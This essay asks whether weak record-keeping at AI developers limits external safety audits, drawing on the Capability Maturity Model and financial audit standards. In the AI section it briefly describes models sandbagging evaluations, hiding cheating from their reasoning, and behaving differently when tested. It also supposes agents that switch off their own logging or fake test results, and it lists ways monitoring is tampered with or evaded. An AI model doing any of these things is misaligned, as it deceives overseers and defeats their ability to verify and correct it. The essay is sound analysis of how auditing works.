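# Whether AI developers' internal process maturity limits what external safety audits can establish

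## The question, and what audit and process maturity mean

In an external safety audit of an AI developer, an independent party tests the company's safety claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to others. Such audits are new, but financial auditors have done comparable work for much longer, and they rely heavily on records that the audited company keeps. The quality of those records depends on the company's process maturity, meaning how far its work follows defined, documented, measured and repeatable processes, with named people responsible for them. The question is how far a lack of process maturity at an AI developer limits what an external auditor can establish about safety.

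In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an outside team that its newest model passed a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can give real help with something like building a biological weapon. The team asks which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) the staff tested. Nobody is sure, because there were several that week. The team also asks whether the model had web search, how many attempts it got at each question, and whether the filters that block harmful answers were on. But the engineer who ran the test has moved to another project, and her script has changed since. Somebody approved the release in a chat message, or possibly in a conversation.

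The team can still report that the company is unable to reconstruct its own test, which is a finding about the company. It can also run its own test on the model the company now sells and report the result for that model. But it can't vouch for the original claim, because the low score may have come from an early checkpoint that later training made more capable, or from a run in which the filters alone kept the score low. The team also has little basis for saying that the company would stop a dangerous model next time, because it can't tell whether anyone's decision depended on the score this time.

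Mix-ups like this are easy to make at a large developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies run many models at once, including different checkpoints, variants for particular customers, research models, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can examine the best-behaved of these and wrongly assume it represents the rest, which the paper calls portfolio blindness. An auditor can also test the right checkpoint but miss that someone has since relaxed a filter or switched on a new tool, so the tested setup no longer matches the deployed one. The paper calls this configuration drift. Both are the auditor's errors, but they are much easier to avoid if somebody at the company knows what is running where.

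### Audit, evaluation and certification

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the biological-weapons test. It yields a score or a set of observed behaviours, and anyone with access to the model can run it, including the developer.

An *audit* is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust its information or know that it meets a standard. An evaluation may be part of the evidence, along with interviews, decision records and security checks. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) likewise argues for auditing the entire development process as well as the finished product.

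A company's own audit department can do some of this work, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for having one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) objects that internal audits are not independent and depend on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, holds that outside assessments, for their part, can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them.

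*Certification* is a standing statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Other people can rely on it without looking at the evidence. Underwriters Laboratories certifies consumer products, and manufacturers pay for the service when buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. An audit may lead to a certificate, or to a report full of reservations and no certificate, as it should in the imagined case. Certification is also difficult for AI because the thing certified keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live" certification, which lapses or triggers a review once the assumptions behind it stop holding. Someone then has to notice that an assumption has failed, and the obvious way is to check the developer's own change records.

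### Three ingredients of maturity

Three parts of maturity matter most to a safety auditor: defined roles, documented processes and reproducible pipelines.

*Defined roles* means that specific people are responsible for specific decisions. At an AI company, a written policy might name the executive who decides whether a dangerous-capability score blocks a release, and someone outside the product team who checks the score first. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor needs to know who is responsible for what, how staff produce documents, and what incentives the writers faced. Without this information, the auditor can't tell how much to trust the documents, even after reading all of them.

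*Documented processes* are written procedures that people actually follow. For the biological-weapons test, the procedure would state which checkpoints to test, how many attempts to allow, when further training calls for a retest, and where to log the result. In software engineering, *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991) called for organisations to estimate a program's size by a procedure with historical data, stated assumptions and a review. It considered it inadequate to write down that "George does our size estimation". The AI equivalent is a safety test that only one engineer knows how to run. Some auditing criteria assume that such documents exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* direct auditors to review the documented planning process and to check whether the company fixed the problems that earlier audits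 found.

A *reproducible pipeline* is a recorded sequence of data, code, settings and model version that lets someone else rerun a test and get a comparable result. The result may not be identical, because models usually answer with some randomness. The record could be an archive that holds the checkpoint's identifier, the exact questions, the tools available to the model and the scoring script. Brundage and colleagues use such records in the audits they call "moderate assurance", where auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to verify that staff conducted them as described. They would also have auditors develop statistical signatures of models to check that customers get the audited model. These signatures partly make up for bad version records, which affects how strongly anyone can claim that process maturity limits audits.

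### The Capability Maturity Model

The best-known scheme for grading an organisation's processes began because the US Defense Department was buying a great deal of software and getting it late. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cites an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts in which the average schedule was 28 months, the average overrun was 20 months, and no project finished on time. In 1986 the Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-sponsored research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors.

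Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) responded with a questionnaire in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*. Their leading premise was that the quality of a software product stems largely from the quality of the process behind it, which is an empirical claim and could be false. They also had a practical reason to look at process. When contractors bid, the project doesn't exist yet, so evaluators had to examine the bidder's current projects and infer how it would handle the next one. A safety auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a developer's next model is in the same position.

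The Capability Maturity Model, or CMM, followed in 1991. Paulk and colleagues set out five maturity levels and described what outsiders could see of a project at each level.

| Level | How the organisation works | What people outside the project can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Ad hoc, sometimes chaotic. Success depends on individuals, and teams drop their procedures in a crisis. | Requirements go in and a product comes out. |
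| 2. Repeatable | Basic management tracks cost, schedule and functionality. Teams can repeat earlier successes on similar work. | The state of the work at milestones, but little in between. |
| 3. Defined | The whole organisation has one documented standard process, which each project adapts. | The steps inside each stage, with accurate and rapid updates. |
| 4. Managed | Staff measure the process and the product and keep both within numerical limits. | Progress and problems in numbers, which allow prediction. |
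| 5. Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to find causes of defects and keep improving the process. | The measured effect of changes to the process itself. |

Paulk and colleagues were thinking of outsiders such as senior managers. Extending the right-hand column to external auditors is an inference, but a fair one, because a company whose own executives can't find out which version is in testing will struggle to show an auditor.

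Most of what the auditors lacked in the imagined case belongs to levels 2 and 3 of this scale. One goal at level 2 is that staff know the status and content of the software baseline, the controlled version from which everyone works. Level 3 adds organisation-wide procedures and a shared understanding of responsibilities. So the dispute over AI audits is mostly about these lower levels, and an auditor has no obvious need for a developer at level 5.

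The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 were partly conjecture. No appraised organisation had reached either level in 1991, so Paulk and colleagues drew on analogies with other industries and a handful of projects. They also listed what the maturity model left out, including expertise in the application domain and hiring competent people. This omission is serious for AI because a developer could follow an immaculate process while using a badly designed test for biological-weapons risks, and a maturity rating would not reveal the flaw. The model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), dates from around 2000, when the Air Force software journal CrossTalk (2000) published an issue introducing it.

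### How an appraisal works

An appraisal is the examination that produces a rating. In 1987, contractors answered yes-or-no questions about their projects, and a visiting team then asked for evidence behind the "yes" answers. A project qualified for a level if the answers were "yes" to at least 80% of all the questions up to that level and at least 90% of the specially marked ones. Humphrey and colleagues conceded that these thresholds were arbitrary.

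By 1991 the questionnaire was only the first step in an appraisal. After its training, the appraisal team collected the answers, picked out areas that needed a closer look, and visited the site to interview staff and read documents. It then wrote up strengths and weaknesses and marked each process area as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The organisation had to satisfy every area at a level to hold that level. A company could commission an appraisal to improve itself, or a buyer could send a team to judge a bidder, which Humphrey called "more like an audit by an outside organization". Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues report that the US Navy and Air Force used the scores in awarding contracts. Humphrey was confident that weak contractors could not fake the records of a well-run project, but later reports of inflated ratings cast doubt on this.

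In *CMM Appraisal Framework, Version 1.0*, Masters and Bothwell (1995) required appraisers to corroborate each observation from multiple independent sources, including the people who did the work or the documents it produced. They noted that a lack of documentation often confirms a weakness. But they also provided a "not rated" result, and thought it better to finish without a rating than to derive one from insufficient data. An appraiser can often treat a missing record as evidence of a weakness because the appraisal is about the process. A safety auditor usually wants to know about the model as well, and a missing log doesn't show whether the model is safe.

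When a company's processes are immature, an auditor who examines one team also learns little about the others. Paulk and colleagues warned that two appraisals of the same company can disagree because they sample different projects, and that the differences between projects may be dramatic at level 1.

### How strong is the claim?

"Immature processes limit audits" can mean three quite different things.

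The strong thesis is that an external audit establishes nothing unless the developer has mature processes. This implies that regulators should wait until developers have put their records in order. Read literally, the thesis fails in the imagined case, because the team could still test the current model. Its defenders can reply that even this test relies on the company to provide the right model in the right configuration. Evidence for the thesis would be a record of audits at disorganised companies whose conclusions, including those from direct tests, proved no more accurate than guesses.

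On the middle thesis, immaturity rules out only some conclusions. Auditors can still establish that the model they received on Tuesday failed a task under specific conditions, but not that the company tested every model before release, because testing today's model can't show what was tested in the past or whether any model was missed. The thesis would be supported if auditors of badly run organisations succeeded at direct checks but failed, or declined to conclude, on questions of history and coverage.

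The weak thesis is that immature processes only make an audit slower and more expensive, because auditors with enough time and access can interview the engineers, rerun the tests and identify models by their signatures. If so, worse processes should increase fees and delays without making the conclusions less accurate. A single well-funded audit with full access that still ended without an opinion because records were missing would be strong evidence against this thesis.

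Other factors may limit audits more than process maturity does. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose, and that the same companies decide what counts as passing. Better record-keeping would not solve either problem. Audits may also improve maturity. Humphrey and colleagues published their criteria in advance partly so that contractors could prepare and improve. If audits have that effect on AI developers, immaturity is a reason to start auditing early.

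### Why the evidence comes from other fields

There is little evidence from AI companies so far. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, apart from early pilots, auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. Some outside teams have since gained deeper access, but too recently to see which of their conclusions hold up. Software contracting, company accounts and the Defense Department's finances offer much longer records.

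These analogies count only if the auditor's conclusion rests on records that the audited party makes for itself, and if some later event, such as a corrected account or a software failure, shows whether the conclusion was right. It also matters whether the auditor can examine the subject of the audit directly. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, don't need tidy records from the target, so their successes provide little evidence about audits that depend on such records.

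Accounting meets the first two conditions well, but it may make the problem look worse than it is, because an AI auditor can rerun a saved checkpoint as often as the budget allows, while an accountant can't rerun last year's sale. It also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a company's books have to balance, and an AI auditor has no similar check to reveal a test that nobody ran. Software is closer in subject matter, but the CMM focused on cost, schedule and ordinary defects, which are common enough to count, unlike catastrophic misuse of a model.

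Differences in speed weaken every comparison with AI developers. Paulk and colleagues expected software organisations to need ten years or more to build a mature process culture, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. A finding about contractors who improved over a decade is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor can establish at an AI company this year.

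## Accounting theory: how records and controls limit an auditor's opinion

Financial auditors rarely turn a company away because its records are messy, and usually check more of the records instead. The profession has a formula for how much more to check, and rules for when no amount of checking is enough. Together these show fairly precisely how weak processes add to an auditor's work and limit what the auditor can conclude.

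### The audit risk model

Suppose a furniture wholesaler reports $40 million of sales. If an auditor approves that figure and it is badly wrong, then an error got into it, the company's own checks missed the error, and so did the auditor's. The audit risk model multiplies the chances of these failures:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The definitions below follow *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

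- *Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud big enough to matter to the people who use them.
- *Inherent risk* is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone takes the company's controls into account. An estimate of what unsold sofas are worth has more of it than a bank balance.
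- *Control risk* is the risk that the company's internal controls won't prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Internal controls are procedures for stopping errors, such as a rule that a clerk matches every invoice to a delivery note before it enters the ledger.
- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own direct checks miss the misstatement. Auditors call these checks substantive testing. One example is writing to the wholesaler's customers to ask what they owe.

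Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only estimate them. Detection risk is different because the auditor can lower it by testing more items or choosing better tests. In practice, then, auditors decide how much audit risk to accept and work backwards:

detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Good controls lower an auditor's assessment of risk only if the auditor tests them. Most countries outside the United States base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the UK edition of ISA 315 published by the country's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, covers auditors who don't plan to test controls. They must assess the risk of misstatement as if the company had no controls, which sets control risk to 1 in the formula. Auditors can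 choose not to test controls even at a well-run company, if direct checks cost less.

The formula is less exact than it looks, because the 20% failure rate for the wholesaler's controls is the auditor's judgment, not a measurement. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, presents the model as a general relationship that some auditors find useful for planning, and cautions that it omits some relevant factors.

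### A worked example

The wholesaler's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and she sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1. After testing the controls, she believes they would miss a material misstatement one time in five, so control risk is 0.2. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.2) = 0.25. If she finds that the clerk has been approving invoices without looking at the delivery notes, she can't rely on the controls at all. Control risk rises to 1, and detection risk must fall to 0.05.

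To get a sample size from these figures, she decides how high an error rate she can tolerate, say 5%. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, a random sample of *n* invoices contains no errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. The sample must be large enough to bring this probability below the detection risk she can allow. With good controls she needs 28 invoices, because 0.95²⁸ is about 0.24. Without them she needs 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. These sample sizes are enough only if she finds no errors.

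The PCAOB gives almost the same number in an example about testing controls. With a tolerable failure rate of 5%, a sample of 60 with no failures is acceptable, but one with two or more may not be. Real substantive tests usually measure errors in dollars, which changes the sample sizes but not the direction of the effect.

So if an important control fails, this auditor has to test 31 more invoices. That number hardly depends on the size of the company, because population size has almost no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. It depends much more on the error rate she needs to rule out. With a tolerable rate of 1%, the two samples would be 138 and 299 invoices.

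She could also get evidence by comparing the reported sales with the warehouse's capacity and the average price of a sofa. Auditors call this kind of check an analytical procedure. The PCAOB's version of the model therefore splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures and similar tests miss the misstatement and the risk that the detailed sample misses it. The table applies that version to the wholesaler, again with an audit risk of 5%, an inherent risk of 1 and a tolerable error rate of 5%.

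| Control risk | Risk that analytical procedures miss the misstatement | Risk allowed for the sample | Invoices to test, if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 14 |

When a company's controls are useless, an auditor with a very good analytical procedure still needs to check fewer invoices than she would with good controls and no such procedure. This is the strongest support for the weak thesis, that immaturity only adds time and cost. The PCAOB reasons similarly that an auditor who underrates a company's controls will do more substantive testing than necessary, so the audit is less efficient but still effective.

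### Where more testing stops helping

The arithmetic works only if every invoice had a chance of being sampled and the auditor can tell whether each one she picks is right. The PCAOB covers such failures under "nonsampling risk", the risk of missing something for reasons unrelated to sample size. In a footnote to the model, it assumes that this risk is negligible. That assumption is most likely to fail at a company with weak controls.

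**Missing items.** Suppose the wholesaler's ledger lists 10,000 bills from suppliers, and another 800 were left in a drawer and never recorded. About 7% of the bills are missing, which is more than the auditor can tolerate. She tests 59 bills from the ledger and finds them all correct, but even testing all 10,000 would not reveal the 800 in the drawer. The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from a source that would include the missing items. Payments made after the end of the year can expose unrecorded bills, and shipping documents can expose unrecorded sales. An auditor can therefore work around weak bookkeeping if there is a second source of records, preferably one that the bookkeepers don't control.

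**Missing papers.** Suppose an auditor picks an invoice and nobody can find the delivery note. If her conclusion would stand even with that invoice counted as wrong, she can leave it. Otherwise she has to look for other evidence, such as confirmation from the customer. By the same arithmetic, counting even one invoice as wrong raises the required sample from 59 to 93. She also has to ask why the note is missing and whether the reason reflects on the honesty of the managers or staff. But a missing paper doesn't prove that the figure is wrong. The PCAOB makes this point about payments with no sign of the required approval, which may still have been proper.

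An auditor can't count last March's phone calls the way she can count sofas in a warehouse. The Financial Reporting Council uses telecommunications revenue as its example of a figure that auditors typically can't verify by substantive testing alone, because calls and data use leave nothing to observe except the company's own electronic records. Auditors instead test whether the company's systems capture each call and bill it correctly. The Council's UK edition of ISA 330, another standard in the series, requires control testing in such cases. If the controls don't work, the auditor has no other way to verify the figure.

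**Records that are unreliable throughout.** The Council also describes a hypothetical company that has badly managed major changes to its computer systems, with little oversight from above. The auditor has serious doubts about the accounting records as a whole, and may decide she is unlikely to find enough evidence for a clean opinion. There is no formula for making that decision. Extra testing offsets a weak control over one figure, but here the documents she would use for it come from the same unreliable systems.

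Under these conditions, immature processes prevent an auditor from reaching some conclusions, as the middle thesis holds. Most of those conclusions concern past events and whether the records are complete. An auditor can usually still check which sofas are in the warehouse today, however bad the books are.

### What must be in place before an audit starts

Auditors don't demand working controls before they accept a client, which counts against the strong thesis that an audit of a disorganised company establishes nothing. The Financial Reporting Council's *Agreeing the Terms of Audit Engagements* (2016), the UK edition of ISA 210, lists the preconditions for an audit. The company must use an acceptable financial reporting framework, because without one the auditor has no suitable criteria to audit against. Management must accept responsibility for the accounts and for whatever internal control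 it considers necessary to keep them free of material misstatement. It must also agree to give the auditor all the relevant information it has and unrestricted access to staff.

Management's acceptance of responsibility doesn't imply that the controls work, and the Council states that the auditor may find deficiencies in them. The Council also notes in its edition of ISA 315 that some owner-managed companies have few structured processes and little documentation, but that auditors may still be able to assess the risks by observing and asking questions. Many such companies would presumably score near the bottom of the five-level Capability Maturity Model.

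But the auditor can't build the missing controls herself, because an independent audit requires that she take no responsibility for the company's accounts or controls. The Council adds that an audit is no substitute for internal control. Someone at the company has to be responsible for its processes, even if they are poor. The Council also requires the auditor to refuse an engagement, unless the law compels her to accept it, if management announces in advance that it will restrict her work so much that she expects to reach no opinion.

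### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps auditors from getting the evidence they need. Under ISA 705, *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, it can come from management, from events outside the company's control such as the destruction of its records, or from the nature and timing of the audit work. The telecommunications problem is an example of the last kind, because substantive testing alone isn't sufficient and the controls are not effective. There is no scope limitation if the auditor can get the evidence another way, even an inconvenient one.

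The auditor's opinion depends on whether she found a misstatement or couldn't rule one out, and on whether its effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures essential to understanding the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
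| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a specific matter. She might do this because the wholesaler overvalued its stock, or because she couldn't examine its stake in a foreign company. In an *adverse opinion*, she concludes that the accounts as a whole do not present the wholesaler's position fairly. In a *disclaimer of opinion*, she gives no opinion because she couldn't get enough evidence to form one.

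People easily confuse adverse opinions with disclaimers. An adverse opinion takes at least as much evidence as a clean one, because the auditor has to know the accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* tells auditors not to disclaim an opinion just because they believe the accounts break the accounting rules. A company with terrible records may escape an adverse opinion because nobody can establish how wrong its figures are.

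The board lists inadequate accounting records among the restrictions that may lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. In its model disclaimer, a company didn't count its inventory in either of two years and no longer has evidence of what its older property cost, and its records don't let the auditor check either figure another way. Auditors have disclaimed an opinion on the US Defense Department's accounts year after year for similar reasons.

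The rules are stricter when management creates the obstacle. ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee management and look for another way to get the evidence. If she still can't get it and the possible effects are pervasive, she must withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion if withdrawal isn't possible. It makes sense to treat a refusal more severely than records lost in a fire, because a company that blocks a test may know what the test would find. Bad record-keeping is hard to classify because it looks like an accident, but it can hide as much as a refusal, and a company may have chosen it. The PCAOB accordingly still counts it as a scope limitation when evidence once existed but is unavailable because of management's own record-retention policy.

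A disclaimer can conceal how much the auditor learned. After disclaiming an opinion on the accounts as a whole, she may not add that a particular item, such as the cash balance, is fairly stated. The PCAOB forbids such "piecemeal opinions" because they tend to overshadow or contradict the disclaimer. It also doesn't let her list the tests she performed. A disclaimer is therefore weak evidence for the strong thesis, since the report would be much the same however many facts the auditor had established.

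The rules let an auditor reach different conclusions about different periods. In another of the PCAOB's model reports, an auditor took over a client too late to observe the stock count at the start of the earlier of two years. The auditor approves the balance sheets at the end of both years, and the income and cash flows for the later year, but disclaims an opinion on the earlier year's income and cash flows because they depend on the opening count, which can no longer be repeated. This illustrates the middle thesis that an auditor can vouch for the present, and for the past as far back as good evidence goes.

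All of this comes from rulebooks, which are evidence of what experienced auditors and their regulators think an auditor may responsibly claim, but don't show how often those claims are right. Measuring that requires data on accounts that companies later had to correct. Statistical studies have generally found that companies with weak controls tend to have less reliable accounts.

### Power's objection: records made for the auditor

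Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued in a 1996 article, "Making Things Auditable", that before auditors can audit something, somebody has to settle what will count as evidence and organisations have to rearrange themselves to supply it. He was disputing the risk model's assumption that a company's records and controls exist for the company's own reasons and the auditor then tests them.

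In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power applied the idea to the spread of auditing since the early 1980s, chiefly in Britain, from company accounts to fields such as medicine, teaching and the environment. He linked this spread to political demands for accountability, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Organisations meanwhile formalised their performance so that outsiders could audit it. The LSE's summary of his research describes auditing as a force for unintended change, with organisations adopting numerical performance measures to make themselves "auditable".

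This could happen without any dishonesty. In a hypothetical hospital, auditors can't judge whether the nurses on a ward care for patients well, so they check whether the ward has a written procedure for handling falls and whether staff have filled in the forms. The ward's manager learns what they look for, and the next year every form is complete and the audit report is positive. The ward is now easier to audit, but patients may be falling just as often, or more often if the nurses now spend an hour a day on forms.

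Suppose the wholesaler's clerk signs every invoice because the auditor looks for signatures, but still never opens the delivery notes. The auditor sees the signatures, lowers her estimate of control risk from 1 to 0.2, and uses the risk model to cut her sample from 59 invoices to 28. The true control risk is still 1, and inherent risk is also 1, so the actual audit risk is the chance that all 28 invoices look right when 5% of invoices are wrong. That chance is about 24%, but she believes it is 5%. If the clerk had signed nothing, she would have tested 59 invoices and met her target. A company that only looks mature can therefore leave an auditor at greater risk of a wrong opinion than one with obviously poor controls.

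The evidence for Power's thesis is thinner than its influence suggests. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised: a focus on the UK, a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", and the lack of a theory of how the effects persist. The second is the most serious, because cases picked for showing the effect can establish that auditability sometimes grows without improvement, but not how often. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* addresses the third by proposing that producing an audit trail, the chain of records an auditor follows, disposes people in the organisation to keep producing it. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show how often auditability grows without improvement.

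The best reply to Power is that auditors can often catch empty record-keeping, because they don't have to trust the records. The wholesaler's auditor can take one sample of invoices, check each for the clerk's signature, and confirm the amount with the customer. If the signatures are all there but the amounts are wrong, the control is a ritual. If an auditor finds more errors than she expected from her assessment of the controls, the PCAOB requires her to revise that assessment and consider changing the other tests that relied on it. Some record-keeping also improves the work directly. A clerk who actually matches invoices to delivery notes will find mistakes while creating the evidence that he checked.

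This reply is convincing for sofas, since the auditor can count them and ask customers what they bought. It is much weaker for phone calls or the quality of nursing, where she has little to compare the records with. Power's argument is therefore strongest where auditors depend most on the company's controls, because there they are least likely to notice that a control is documented but not carried out.

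## Applying the theory to AI: which safety claims need the developer's records

An auditor can check some safety claims about AI for herself, but she can check others only in the developer's own records.

The table lists six claims a developer might make about a new model, starting with the one that depends least on the developer's records.

| Claim | Record that would support it | What an outsider can establish without that record |
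|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint did X when the evaluator tested it | The evaluator's own transcript and the checkpoint's identifier | That whichever model answered did X |
| The released model is the one the evaluator tested | A digital fingerprint of the tested model and a dated list of its settings, both matched to the release | That the two models behave alike on the same questions |
| The test drew out the model's full ability | The developer's own best scores and the methods behind them | That the model can do at least what it did in the test |
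| Training did not teach the model to hide evidence | The training data, what the training rewarded, and checkpoints from before and after each stage | That the evaluator's methods found no sign of hiding |
| Safeguards cover all internal use | A complete list of internal uses, with monitoring logs for each | That one particular use lacked safeguards, if the evaluator comes across it |
| Decisions followed the published policy | Dated decisions, with the test results the deciders had at the time | What staff remember, and whether the public dates fit the policy |

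If a model writes a working cyberattack in front of an evaluator, she has established that it can write one, even if its developer's internal processes are chaotic. But she still needs the developer to tell her which checkpoint she tested. Manheim complains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that published evaluations sometimes omit the model version and the tools it had, so readers can't tell which system the score describes.

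Matching the tested model to the released one is harder because developers keep changing models right up to release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough time for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change significantly in those 20 days. Without a release record, an evaluator can use the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues propose. These may detect significant changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but little research has examined whether they would catch a new filter or a change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The evaluator could avoid the need for matching by waiting to test the public product, but by then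 a dangerous model would already be in use, and the product's filters and usage limits can hide what the underlying model can do.

When an evaluator tests a model's full ability, a success proves that the model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The developer's records help because an evaluator who gets a score of 35% will reconsider it if the company's engineers got 60%. But even perfect records wouldn't establish the model's full ability, since the engineers may have missed something too. A model might also underperform on purpose, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a developer could then release it with too few safeguards. Model access and the science of testing probably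 limit what an audit can establish about full ability more than process maturity does.

The claim about training shows how a missing record can make a direct test misleading. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model might stop cheating, or it might only stop mentioning it, and the transcripts would look equally clean in both cases. Unless an evaluator knows about the penalty, she will count clean reasoning as good evidence of honesty when she should give it little weight. More testing of the same kind won't correct her mistake. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes a related problem in which a model capable of deception could appear benign in every test if it can tell tests from real use. An evaluator can look for hiding more directly if she can examine the model's internals, or compare the model with a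 checkpoint from before the penalty, provided the developer saved one.

The last two claims concern coverage and history. A single unmonitored agent refutes the claim that safeguards cover all internal use, but confirming the claim requires a complete list of uses. An evaluator who arrives in June can observe June's release decisions, but she has to reconstruct March's from documents and the memories of people who already know how those decisions turned out. Some records are also useless unless staff make them in time. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* suggests judging a model's safety partly by whether it turns out more capable than its developer predicted, which only works if staff write down the prediction before training starts.

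### When a fifth of the logs are missing

Suppose a developer's staff ran AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) 10,000 times inside the company last quarter. The company claims that no run broke its safety rules, for instance by accessing a system the agent had no permission to use. It logged only 8,000 of the runs. An auditor who would recognise any violation in the logs reads all 8,000 and finds none.

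The failure rate across the 10,000 runs could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 2,000 unlogged runs broke the rules, to 20%, if all of them did. The 8,000 clean logs are compatible with any rate in that range, so the auditor can't lower the worst case by reading them more carefully.

Reading every log told her little more than a small random sample would have. If she had read only 59 logs at random and found them clean, she could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the logged runs broke the rules, by the same arithmetic as for the furniture wholesaler's invoices. In the worst case, 24% of all 10,000 runs would then have broken the rules. Reading the other 7,941 logs lowers that figure by only four percentage points.

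It's unlikely that all 2,000 unlogged runs broke the rules. How much the missing logs matter depends on why they are missing. If a faulty disk lost them at random, each violation had a one in five chance of being in an unlogged run, and there was only a 4% chance that two violations would both be in unlogged runs. The auditor could then be 96% confident that there was at most one violation in all 10,000 runs. But engineers may have switched off logging for experiments with looser restrictions, in which case the unlogged runs are the riskiest ones. An agent may even have switched it off itself. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs somebody at the company who knows when and why the logging stopped.

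She can also look for a second source. Suppose the company's network records list the unlogged runs and show which systems each agent contacted. If she checks 59 of the 2,000 unlogged runs at random and finds no violations, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 2,000 broke the rules, which is less than 1% of all runs.

| What the auditor does, finding no violations | Highest failure rate she can't rule out |
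|---|---|
| Reads 59 of the 8,000 logs | 24% |
| Reads 299 of the 8,000 logs | 20.8% |
| Reads all 8,000 logs | 20% |
| Reads all 8,000 logs and checks 59 unlogged runs in the network records | 1% |
| Reads all 8,000 logs and establishes that the others disappeared at random | 0.01% |

So a developer with bad logs may still be auditable if it has another record that doesn't depend on them. But that record has to capture the behavior being audited. Network records would reveal an agent that contacted a forbidden server, but not one that faked its test results.

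The example also makes the auditor's job easier by assuming she knows there were 10,000 runs. If she got her count from the logging system, she would see 8,000 runs and a perfect safety record. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power in order to find undisclosed activity. If the logs explain only 80% of the computing time spent on agents, the missing activity could be 2,000 ordinary runs or a few very large ones. The method is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels of their scheme to rely on what a company reports about its computing.

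### The four AI Assurance Levels

That scheme is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what AI auditors take on trust. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors assume less and check more for themselves. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors take on trust | What they can still miss |
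|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas they sample are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
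| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little, mainly that well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

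At AAL-1, auditors send requests to several checkpoints of one system and can switch its safety filters on and off. They interview key staff and read an organisation chart, but rely on the company's own statements about how it trained the model. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That claim is mostly about how a checkpoint behaved in tests, and it goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

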